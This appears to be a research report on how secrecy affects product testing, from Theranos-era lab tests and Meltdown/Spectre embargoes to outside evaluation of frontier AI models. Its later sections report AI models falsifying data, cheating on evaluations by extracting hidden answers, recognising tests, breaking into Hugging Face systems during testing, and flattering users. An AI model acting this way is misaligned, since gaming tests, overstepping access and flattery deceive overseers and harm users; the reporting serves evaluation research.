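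Laboratory-developed tests still face some outside checks. The FDA still claims authority over some of the components and software that laboratories use, according to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026). A company might therefore need permission for a new kind of blood-collection tube, but not for every test it ran on the blood inside. New York State reviews certain laboratory-developed tests before laboratories may use them. Some insurers also assess whether a test is valid and useful before agreeing to pay for it, but customers who pay for their own tests, as many of Theranos's did, don't have the protection of an insurer's review.

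A bill introduced in Congress in May 2026 would settle the legal question by declaring that laboratory-developed tests are not medical devices. It would give the main responsibility for them to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which already oversees laboratories, and in some respects expand the requirements for validity and openness. In July that agency and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for public comments on updating the laboratory rules, which had changed little since 1992, according to the National Law Review. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* noted that the subjects included how laboratories should validate the tests they develop.

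### Products that keep changing

Confidential filing could work for many products besides medicines. A regulator can read secret files about a car, an app or an AI model as easily as files about a drug, and some governments already review AI models in confidence. But the regulator also needs the power to stop a sale, because without it, companies with more to hide are less likely to cooperate.

The trials themselves are harder to copy. A drug's molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so a company can test it for several years and the results will still apply. If a company changes its product every month, the version tested in a year-long trial is about twelve updates old when the trial ends. To put every version through trials like a drug's, the company would have to either release far fewer updates or run very short trials, which would miss harms that develop slowly.

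One compromise is to agree in advance on which changes need new tests. Since 2022, American law has allowed makers of medical devices to submit a plan for future changes. Once the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without new applications. This suits changes whose effects are easy to measure, such as a small adjustment to software that reads scans, but it helps much less when an update gives the product abilities nobody planned for.

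Where there is no licensing regulator, large buyers can do part of its job by refusing to pay for untested products. Outsiders can also buy a product and test it themselves without the maker's consent or secrets, but only once it is on sale. Kidd and colleagues did this with Theranos's blood tests, using volunteers in Phoenix, when the company had been serving customers for almost two years.

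## What have software and device makers missed by testing only among insiders?

Google Buzz, the iPhone 4 and Apple Maps reached the public with faults that in-house testing missed or underrated. Secrecy probably contributed to the problems with Maps, but the evidence is weak for the other two. Secrecy did the clearest harm when an embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre kept programmers from discussing the fixes they were writing.

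### Google Buzz and its 20,000 testers

Google added Buzz, a social network, to Gmail in February 2010. It had tested Buzz on more than 20,000 employees, according to eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated Google Says*. But it had skipped its Trusted Tester programme, which gives employees' friends and families confidential access to new products.

Buzz automatically made users follow the people they emailed most, as Out-Law News explained, and other people could often see these lists. Google received thousands of complaints. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, said the contacts at risk of exposure included ex-spouses, patients, students and competitors.

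Google tested Buzz on 20,000 of its employees. An engineer trying it at work probably emails mostly colleagues, and a therapist whose most frequent contacts are patients is unlikely to work at Google. If the testers had been a random sample of Gmail users, a problem affecting one user in 5,000 would have had a 98% chance of affecting at least one of them.

Within days, Google made the option to hide the lists easier to find, then replaced automatic following with suggestions. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that other people could still become a user's followers automatically, so users had to keep checking and blocking them. The FTC later charged Google with violating its own privacy policy.

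Two of the three conditions for blaming secrecy hold, since Google could easily have run the missing trial, and employees' friends and relatives would probably have included people with more sensitive contacts. But secrecy doesn't appear to be why Google skipped it. CircleID's *Google Buzzkill*, citing the BBC, reported that the team bypassed the usual trials to launch quickly. Trusted Testers also already had to keep products confidential, so using them would have carried little risk of a leak.

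Bradley Horowitz, a Google executive, later said that building a product like Buzz "under wraps" was the wrong approach, according to Silicon UK's *Google Surprised By Negative Backlash Against Buzz*. But he was arguing for more dialogue with users, not explaining why this trial had not happened.

### The iPhone 4's disguise

The iPhone 4, which Apple released in June 2010, used its metal rim as an antenna. Some owners lost most of their signal when their grip covered a black strip at the phone's lower left corner. Xconomy's *Was ‘Antennagate’ a Side Effect of Apple’s Secrecy Culture?* (2010) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, because of secrecy, the phone did not get the kind of real-world testing that exposes such problems in other makers' phones.

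Apple did take the phone off its premises, but at least sometimes in disguise. The prototype found in a bar that spring was in a case that made it look like an older iPhone, according to HotHardware's *Did a BFF and Secrecy Hide the iPhone 4's Antenna Problems?*. A case keeps the user's hand off the metal, so a disguised phone might work well where a bare one would fail. Consumer Reports (2010) found that Apple's own Bumper case reduced the signal loss, and Apple in effect fixed the fault by giving owners free cases.

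Location may have mattered as much as the disguise. HotHardware noted that reception was very good at Apple's headquarters, which could have hidden the problem even from people testing bare phones. Similarly, Consumer Reports staff could not at first reproduce the fault at their testing centre in Yonkers, New York, but the signal dropped repeatedly when they tried a few miles north.

Apple disputed the criticism. In an open letter on 2 July, Apple (2010) wrote that the complaints had surprised it, and that gripping almost any mobile phone in certain ways reduces its reception by at least one bar. The company also blamed a formula that made its phones display too many bars, so a small drop from a weak signal could look like a large drop from a strong one. At a press conference two weeks later, it described test laboratories that cost over $100 million and contained 17 chambers for measuring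 antennas.

At the same event, Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, dismissed a Bloomberg report that the company had known of the risk, calling it "a total crock". If Bloomberg was right, Apple knew of the risk despite its secrecy, but the secrecy may have kept it from learning how often customers would run into the problem.

Engineers could have tested the phones without their disguises at home or in a parked car, and doing so somewhere with a weak signal would probably have revealed the fault. But the claim that secrecy prevented such tests rests on unnamed sources who spoke after the failure. Nobody outside Apple knows how many of the phones in its field tests were disguised, or for how much of the time.

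### Maps that worked in Cupertino

In September 2012 Apple replaced Google's maps on the iPhone with its own. According to Cult of Mac's *Thank Apple Maps disaster for public betas of iOS and macOS*, the new maps showed badly warped landscapes and, in Fairbanks, Alaska, directed airport visitors across a taxiway.

Apple had tested the maps among its staff in Cupertino, California, where it has its headquarters. Eddy Cue, who later took charge of Maps, said in 2016 that the maps of that area were "pretty darn good", so the problem was not obvious to people who lived there. The Map Room's *How the Apple Maps Debacle Changed Apple's Culture* (2016) quotes him as saying that Apple had never been able to take the maps to a large number of users, but now did.

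This is better evidence than we have for the iPhone 4, because a named executive admitted a mistake. Users in a few dozen other cities would almost certainly have found errors. But Cue was speaking four years later, and the claim that secrecy was the cause comes from TechCentral.ie's *Apple Maps is the reason the iOS public beta exists* (2016), not from him. He also said that Apple had underestimated the task, which it gave to a small, isolated team, according to TechRadar's *Apple admits to being 'embarrassed' by early Maps*. A company that thinks a job is easy has less reason to test the result widely. Apple could also have checked the maps in secret by sending employees to compare them with the streets of other cities.

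Apple apologised, corrected the maps on its servers over the following years and began offering public betas of its operating systems, though it has not done the same for its phones. The betas come after Apple has announced the software, so it can still surprise competitors and then let the public test for a couple of months before the release.

### Meltdown and Spectre

To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of data it can reach quickly. By timing how long the processor takes to fetch data, an attacker can work out the contents of memory they shouldn't be able to read. In 2017 several groups of researchers found ways to do this, which became known as Meltdown and Spectre. The flaws were most dangerous on shared cloud computers,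 where one customer might read another's passwords.

Repairs required changes to operating systems and to microcode, the low-level instructions that chipmakers can update inside a processor. The companies therefore agreed on an embargo until 9 January 2018.

The table shows who learned what and when. The first date comes from *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018), which Manion gave to the US Senate as an analyst at the CERT Coordination Center. The centre, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps companies coordinate repairs to security flaws. The rest of the table follows *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019), a talk by Thomas Gleixner, who maintains part of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system).

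| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Researchers report the flaws to chipmakers |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others learn of them |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other Linux companies learn of them but may not talk to each other |
| October | Some kernel maintainers learn part of the Meltdown story |
| November | A researcher notices the Meltdown repair in a beta version of Windows |
| 21 December | Intel tells the kernel maintainers about Spectre |
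| 3 January 2018 | The flaws become public, six days early |

Intel, which coordinated the response, dealt with each Linux company through a separate team. Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said Intel never told Oracle about the security bugs, according to eWeek. MacSurfer's *Linus Torvalds talks frankly about Intel security bugs* reports that Intel also excluded Debian, a large volunteer Linux project, and let the others talk to one another only in the last week of December.

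Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reported that the CERT Coordination Center first heard of the chip flaws when they became public. US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, also first heard of them then. According to Digital Trends, Intel saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws and did not think they threatened critical infrastructure.

Many of the repairs then caused trouble.

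| Repair | What went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's microcode | Computers rebooted unexpectedly | Intel advised everyone to stop installing it on 22 January |
| Windows update for some AMD computers | They would not start | Microsoft paused the update |
| Update for Windows 7 and Server 2008 | Any user could take complete control of the computer | Microsoft corrected it in March |
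| Three sets of Linux patches for Spectre | All were broken | Developers reworked them in public |

There is unusually good evidence that secrecy kept people from testing together. In emails from January 2018, kernel developers complained about missing documentation. On 3 January, the cloud company DigitalOcean told customers that the "strict embargo" had limited its understanding of the flaws.

Secrecy explains the Linux failures best. Kernel developers normally bring in whichever experts they need and work with all the distributors (the companies and projects that package Linux for users). A wider private review was possible and would probably have exposed patches as bad as these. Instead, the maintainers had 13 days over Christmas between hearing of Spectre and its publication.

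The case is weaker for Intel and Microsoft. Intel had known of the flaws for about six months and could have tested its microcode on its own processors for as long as it liked. Microsoft said the AMD chips did not match the documentation it had received, but it would have discovered this by starting one of the affected computers in its own laboratory. Manion blamed the bad repairs on the complexity of processors and operating systems and, in some cases, a lack of lead time.

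After Spectre, the kernel developers and the companies agreed to end compartmentation and share full information about later processor flaws, while still keeping each flaw under embargo. Developers who joined a response team pledged confidentiality, and anyone who broke the pledge could not work on future flaws. The team could bring in more experts as needed. Gleixner described work on the next three groups of flaws as "almost business as usual". He helped design the new rules, so he is not a neutral judge, but his account suggests that separating the programmers had done more damage than the embargo.

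### How long, and for how many people?

The basic argument for an embargo is that publishing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers more than users, most of whom can do nothing about it. Intel gave this reason for keeping the Spectre and Meltdown flaws quiet, according to SC Magazine's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal*. Even Manion, who thought the companies had worried too much about leaks, called the process "reasonably successful", because large companies protected many users at once.

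Manion wanted to tell more people for a shorter time. He accepted that each extra person makes a leak more likely, but over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations his centre had told in confidence. His advice fits the earlier arithmetic, which favoured short tests with many people. But an embargo has to last as long as the slowest essential repair, which can take months for processors.

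Testing a fix can also reveal a flaw before its embargo ends. The Meltdown fixes appeared in the Windows beta and in public Linux patches weeks before the planned announcement. According to SecurityWeek, the companies made the announcement early because outsiders had worked out from such preparations that something was badly wrong with processors.

Very late notice may be useless. Microsoft had a programme that warned qualified governments of flaws five days before publication, but Meltdown and Spectre became public six days ahead of schedule. Companies also have difficulty telling only some governments. Manion told Defense One (2018) that companies could hardly avoid notifying people outside the United States, and had little control over what those people told their own governments.

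For ordinary software flaws, embargoes are much shorter. An older version of *Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, gave a default of about seven days between a report and its disclosure. It noted that distributors usually want at least a few days to test a patch, so the embargo also serves as their test period.

### What AI has done to embargoes

An embargo protects users only if attackers do not find the flaw themselves. Suppose, using made-up rates, that there is a 0.1% chance each day that they do. The flaw then has a 91% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If AI tools raise the daily rate to 2%, that chance falls to 16%, though the flaw still has an 87% chance of staying secret for seven days. The risk of rediscovery does not depend on how many people share the secret, so it weakens the argument for keeping the group of testers small as well as the argument for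 waiting.

AI has made rediscovery much more common. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* that Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in October 2026.

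Maintainers of open-source software began to question embargoes that spring. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who works on the cloud software OpenStack, described being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw AI had helped to uncover, and to stop working on such flaws in secret. In May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, argued that a bug found with ordinary AI tools is by definition not secret. Peisach (2026) replied in *Documentation* that such a bug is still hard to find, and that announcing it shows attackers where to look.

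The kernel developers adopted a compromise in May and expanded it in November. People who find a bug with AI now submit the fix through the public process but send the working exploit to the maintainers privately. According to the new guide, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day, so keeping it secret "would protect nobody" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users still go to the kernel's private list.

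Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, is shortening its deadlines. Since 2021 it had given vendors 90 days to repair a flaw, and often another 30 for users to install the repair. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team would now publish each flaw after 90 days, whether or not a repair existed. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. She argued that the extra 30 days had become pointless because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its repair almost immediately.

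Some vendors that Project Zero consulted feared that a sudden change would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also worried that a strict deadline would make them fix minor flaws before more serious ones that someone else had reported. Red Hat has also resisted pressure to move faster. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argued that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on human judgement and trust.

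So far the number of embargoes has changed more than their length. Openwall, a security project, runs a private mailing list where people warn Linux distributors about security flaws before announcing them publicly. The list received 44 reports from January to July 2025, with a median embargo of 7.0 days (Openwall, 2025). It received 91 in the same months of 2026, and the median embargo from January to October was 6.7 days (Openwall, 2026). The longest embargo of 2026 lasted 58 days and was for a report labelled "AI slop" in the eventual public announcement. These figures leave out flaws that people no longer bother to embargo.

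Some embargoes failed almost at once. On 7 May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim told the private list about Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws, and asked for five days of secrecy, but the embargo lasted about four hours. According to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026), Kim had followed standard practice by posting a patch publicly without mentioning its importance, but someone else noticed what it was for. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that Kim then published his own exploit, at the maintainers' request, before users had a patch to install.

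One of the Dirty Frag patches also introduced a new vulnerability, which remained for about nine days, according to a message from Kim quoted in Schaumann (2026), *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. The patch dated from 5 May, two days before the embargo broke, so the leak did not cause the mistake. But the mistake shows how easily a quick repair can go wrong, and shorter deadlines will leave vendors less time to check their repairs.

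### Betas, gradual rollout and reversal

Software makers can get real-world testing without giving up secrecy for long. Some run a confidential beta, such as Google's Trusted Tester programme, and Linux distributors do much the same for security patches. A developer can also let people use a product without telling them what it is, as AI companies do when they offer unnamed models to the public.

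In a gradual rollout, the maker releases the product to a small share of users and waits for complaints before going further. Suppose an update breaks one phone in 1,000. If the maker sends it to a million phones at once, about 1,000 of them break. If the maker starts with 10,000 phones, the update breaks about ten, and the chance that it breaks none is about one in 22,000. A fault that affects one phone in 100,000 would probably get through the first stage, but it would break only about ten of the million phones.

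Being able to reverse a change limits the damage from faults that testing misses. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) describes feature flags, settings on a company's server that turn parts of a program on or off. In 2019 Apple used one to disable group calls in its FaceTime app after users discovered that callers could eavesdrop on people who had not answered. A company can test its software in advance with the flag on and off, so it does not need to release untested code in an emergency. Meta has gone further by building two versions of a video-calling library into the same program, so that it can move users back to the old version if the new one has problems.

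These methods work best when a fault is noticed quickly and does no lasting harm, and neither was true of Buzz. Some of the people it exposed may not have known until an ex-spouse or employer had already seen their contacts, and changing the software could not undo that. A gradual rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it would not have reduced the harm to each of them.

Hardware is also hard to fix after release. Apple could give iPhone 4 owners a case but could not move the antenna, and completely fixing most of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws required newly designed processors. Even a software update can force owners to return a device if it leaves the device unable to start or receive another update. Project Zero still makes rare exceptions to its disclosure deadlines, as it did for Meltdown and Spectre.

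Security repairs pose a different problem, because attackers can study them. A vendor that gives a patch to 1% of users and waits a week for complaints also gives attackers a week to learn from it and attack the other 99%. Reversing the patch reopens the hole. When Intel withdrew its microcode, the reboots stopped, but computers lost part of their protection against Spectre. Turning off the vulnerable feature avoids both problems if users can do without it until the vendor has tested a proper repair. That was possible with group video calls but not with processors.

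## Has secrecy shortened outside testing of frontier AI models?

Outside evaluators often have about a week with a frontier AI model before its release, and in 2026 some had only three days. People involved have mostly blamed competition and haste for the short testing periods, and there is little direct evidence that secrecy was the cause. Secrecy has more clearly limited what evaluators may publish.

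### Months, weeks and days

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, but that testers had only days to examine its new model, o3. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said automation had made its testing more efficient.

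The decline was probably less steep than this comparison suggests. The six months seem to cover GPT-4's whole testing period, not the time any one evaluator had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch but did not publish how long each could use the model. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, complained that it had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini "over only three weeks", which is still more than a few days. Other testers may well have had less time.

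Most of the figures in the table come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Using Claude Opus 4.6, miclchen compiled the list from company and evaluator reports, then spot-checked the results. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, Apollo Research is a company that tests models for deception, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

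| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
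| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These times have both risen and fallen. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, so it was growing when the Financial Times reported a decline. The AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days in less than three months. The 2026 figures are mostly short, but there are only three of them, and companies often don't disclose how long outside evaluators had.

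Some companies say they give outside evaluators much longer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind gave at least one evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro between three and five weeks, and xAI gave at least one evaluator of Grok-4 more than five weeks. Neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot easily check these figures.

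The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most tests. Of the evaluators in the table, only METR came close to this, receiving its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release.

### How much can an evaluator do in three days?

A short test can still find rare behaviour if the company lets the evaluator run enough queries. Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days. For two of those days, it could run many queries quickly and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, as it did with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

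Many evaluators do not get that many queries. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they often had to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Some also said they had days with a model instead of weeks.

Lack of time does more harm to work that is hard to automate, such as inventing new tests and interpreting strange results. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. With Astra, Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time and partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. The AISI also said that limited time had reduced the depth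 of its work on how well people can monitor Astra. It did not finish testing this on tasks where Astra acts as an agent.

Outside testers may also be unable to check final changes to safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI's own red-teaming confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) OpenAI had verified, but the AISI could not properly test that version. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

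### Haste or secrecy?

A company can give evaluators more time by delaying the release or by granting them access earlier. A delay may let competitors get ahead, while earlier access means more people know about the model for longer. So if competition is what shortens testing, we would expect companies to be reluctant to delay, and if secrecy is, we would expect them to be reluctant to grant early access.

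The best evidence concerns companies' wish to avoid delay. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". Axios attributed short testing to the fast pace of development and the rising cost of computing power. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tests were short and access was limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. A company can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to give the AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

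OpenAI showed that early access is possible by giving outside red teamers versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, more than two months before its launch, while the model was still in training. But an unfinished model may behave differently from the one the public gets. A former technical employee called testing such versions bad practice, although OpenAI said they were nearly identical to the final models. A company might therefore keep evaluators waiting simply because the model isn't ready.

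Evaluators take secrecy seriously. According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know who made it, what it can do and when the tests will take place. They refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda", and nobody else at METR can see its answers. METR also warns staff not to bet on prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge, and not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they do have access to.

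This is compartmentation, and it could weaken a test in the same way it hampered the Linux developers repairing Spectre. A METR researcher who doesn't know about a model can't help prepare for it or notice something odd in its answers. However, METR shares its test tasks and software more widely among its staff, so they can do much of the preparation before any model arrives. METR does not say that the rules have reduced its testing time.

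The fear of leaks is reasonable too. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. But a company deciding whether to give METR a secret model for a month instead of a week would have to consider such attacks.

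Companies also show unreleased models to many outsiders who aren't testing safety. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 on their own work before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI listed nine outside organisations that had tested the safety of GPT-5. If a company can trust 200 partners to keep a model secret, giving nine evaluators a few more weeks seems unlikely to add much risk. One possible reason to limit their time is that evaluators sometimes get versions without safeguards, which would do more harm in the wrong hands than the customer version.

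The public record thus shows that haste has led to short tests, but not that secrecy has. The record is limited, however, because companies rarely explain how they chose the length of a test, and some may have shortened tests for both reasons.

A limited release can ease the conflict between secrecy and testing, because the company can keep testing once the model is no longer secret. OpenAI said it would do this during the preview of its GPT-5.6 models.

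### What an evaluator may say

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) contains extracts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the information they must keep confidential includes OpenAI's unreleased models, the outputs of those models, any work the evaluators produce by using them, and the terms of the contract.

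Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model will help to plan a cyberattack if the user phrases the request in a certain way. Under the published terms, its position would be roughly as follows:

1. It may tell OpenAI but nobody else. It may not warn another AI company whose model might have the same fault, and the extracts contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator.
2. If it wants to publish the finding before the model's release, it needs OpenAI's written approval.
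3. Once the model is public, it can repeat the test on the public version. If the fault is still there, it can generally publish that result without approval.
4. If it found the fault only in an earlier version, or in one without safeguards, the result stays confidential because OpenAI never released that version. The evaluator needs approval even to say that the fault existed.
5. After two years, most of the information stops being confidential, but trade secrets do not. A law or court order can require disclosure sooner, though the evaluator must try to limit what it reveals and let OpenAI take part in the case.

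The evaluator has different names in the extracts, which seem to come from more than one contract, so these rights may vary by contract. One extract requires OpenAI's approval for any research publication based on the evaluator's work and states no exception for released models.

The fourth step matters most for the public. Evaluators usually work on versions that differ at least slightly from the released model, and the most revealing tests often use versions without safeguards. An evaluator who doubts that OpenAI has repaired a fault can test the public model, but risks breaching the contract by telling others what to look for.

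OpenAI says non-disclosure agreements allow it to share confidential information that helps evaluators do their work. It says it reviews their publications to protect that information and check facts, and that it tries to allow publication where it can. It offers to pay all its evaluators, whatever they find. As with software flaws, the case for confidentiality is strongest for a fault that OpenAI has not yet fixed.

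Without OpenAI's approval, evaluators may have to wait two years to publish results from unreleased versions, far longer than a typical software embargo. By then, several newer models will probably have replaced the one they tested. The Chinese company Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its evaluators could publish without approval after a model's release, while xAI said its evaluators could publish after a review and possible redactions. Google DeepMind's own experts wrote the reports on what outside evaluators had found.

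In practice, OpenAI seems to have used its powers lightly. METR noted at the top of its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) added that both sides informally understood that the review was only meant to catch confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it called such reviews "very reasonable".

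Still, METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator that relies on a company for access to the next model may also soften its criticism without being asked. METR tries to limit its dependence on companies by refusing payment, but it accepts free access to models.

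### Deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol

Apollo Research (2026) raised a different objection in May, arguing that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about whether people could lose control of an AI model. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows that deep access does not guarantee a usable result.

OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a version without its usual restrictions. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI updated some of the answers it had given for METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. METR then tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the task length, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time.

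Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its early submissions contained hidden code that would reveal how METR planned to test its work. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
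|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the runs that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Nothing in METR's account suggests that secrecy caused the problem. METR did not blame a lack of time either, though more time might have let it write tasks that were harder to cheat on.

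METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. Although METR had unusually good access, it based this main conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on OpenAI's own results from other tests, which OpenAI had shared with it.

OpenAI's reports of Sol's misbehaviour inside the company also reassured METR somewhat, because they suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR warned that if a future model seemed to misbehave less, it might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought that a traditional test before release could not tell the difference, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

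### Models at work before release

An outside test shortly before release can also come too late, because AI companies use their models internally first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 had finished only after broad internal use of the model. xAI said that all outside safety tests of Grok-4 had finished before broad internal use.

In January 2025, METR argued that models could be dangerous before their public release. In July 2026, during safety testing by OpenAI, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote that public release was "just no longer the important barrier for harm". He and some other evaluators want outside testing to happen during training.

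After the incident, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly, encrypted saved versions of Astra and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. New versions had to pass alignment tests before internal use and then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also paused any work that did not yet meet the new rules. OpenAI's description of these changes does not mention any role for outside evaluators.

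Secrecy is a more plausible obstacle to outside testing when a company is using a model internally than in the weeks before a launch. The model may be months from an announcement, and outsiders may not know it exists. The company also has no launch date by which it must finish a system card. But there is no public record of a company refusing an outside test of an internal model specifically to keep the model secret.

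A few outsiders have tested the systems that companies use to monitor their models internally. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October METR reported on a similar three-week test of OpenAI's system by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests found several new vulnerabilities. Each involved only one or two outsiders and lasted longer than most of the model tests in the table above. So companies can give outsiders several weeks with a sensitive system if they choose to.

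Anthropic has also shared secret documents with METR, but after it had released the model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's 11 February report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes reviews that focus on what happens inside AI companies. Evaluators would examine incidents involving a company's own models, whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of new models. A company could arrange these reviews at any time, even with no release planned.

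## How well do in-house tests and simulations predict an AI model's behaviour in use?

Tests on invented prompts poorly predict how often an AI model will misbehave in use, and models increasingly detect such tests. A developer can make better forecasts by replaying real conversations through an unreleased model, without revealing it to anyone outside the company. But replays miss rare faults, and even a trial on real users can mislead a developer who measures the wrong thing.

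### A flattering update

OpenAI made that mistake in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's tests. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

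The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers inside the company, who talk to each new model. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem.

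OpenAI went ahead because the users in the live trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

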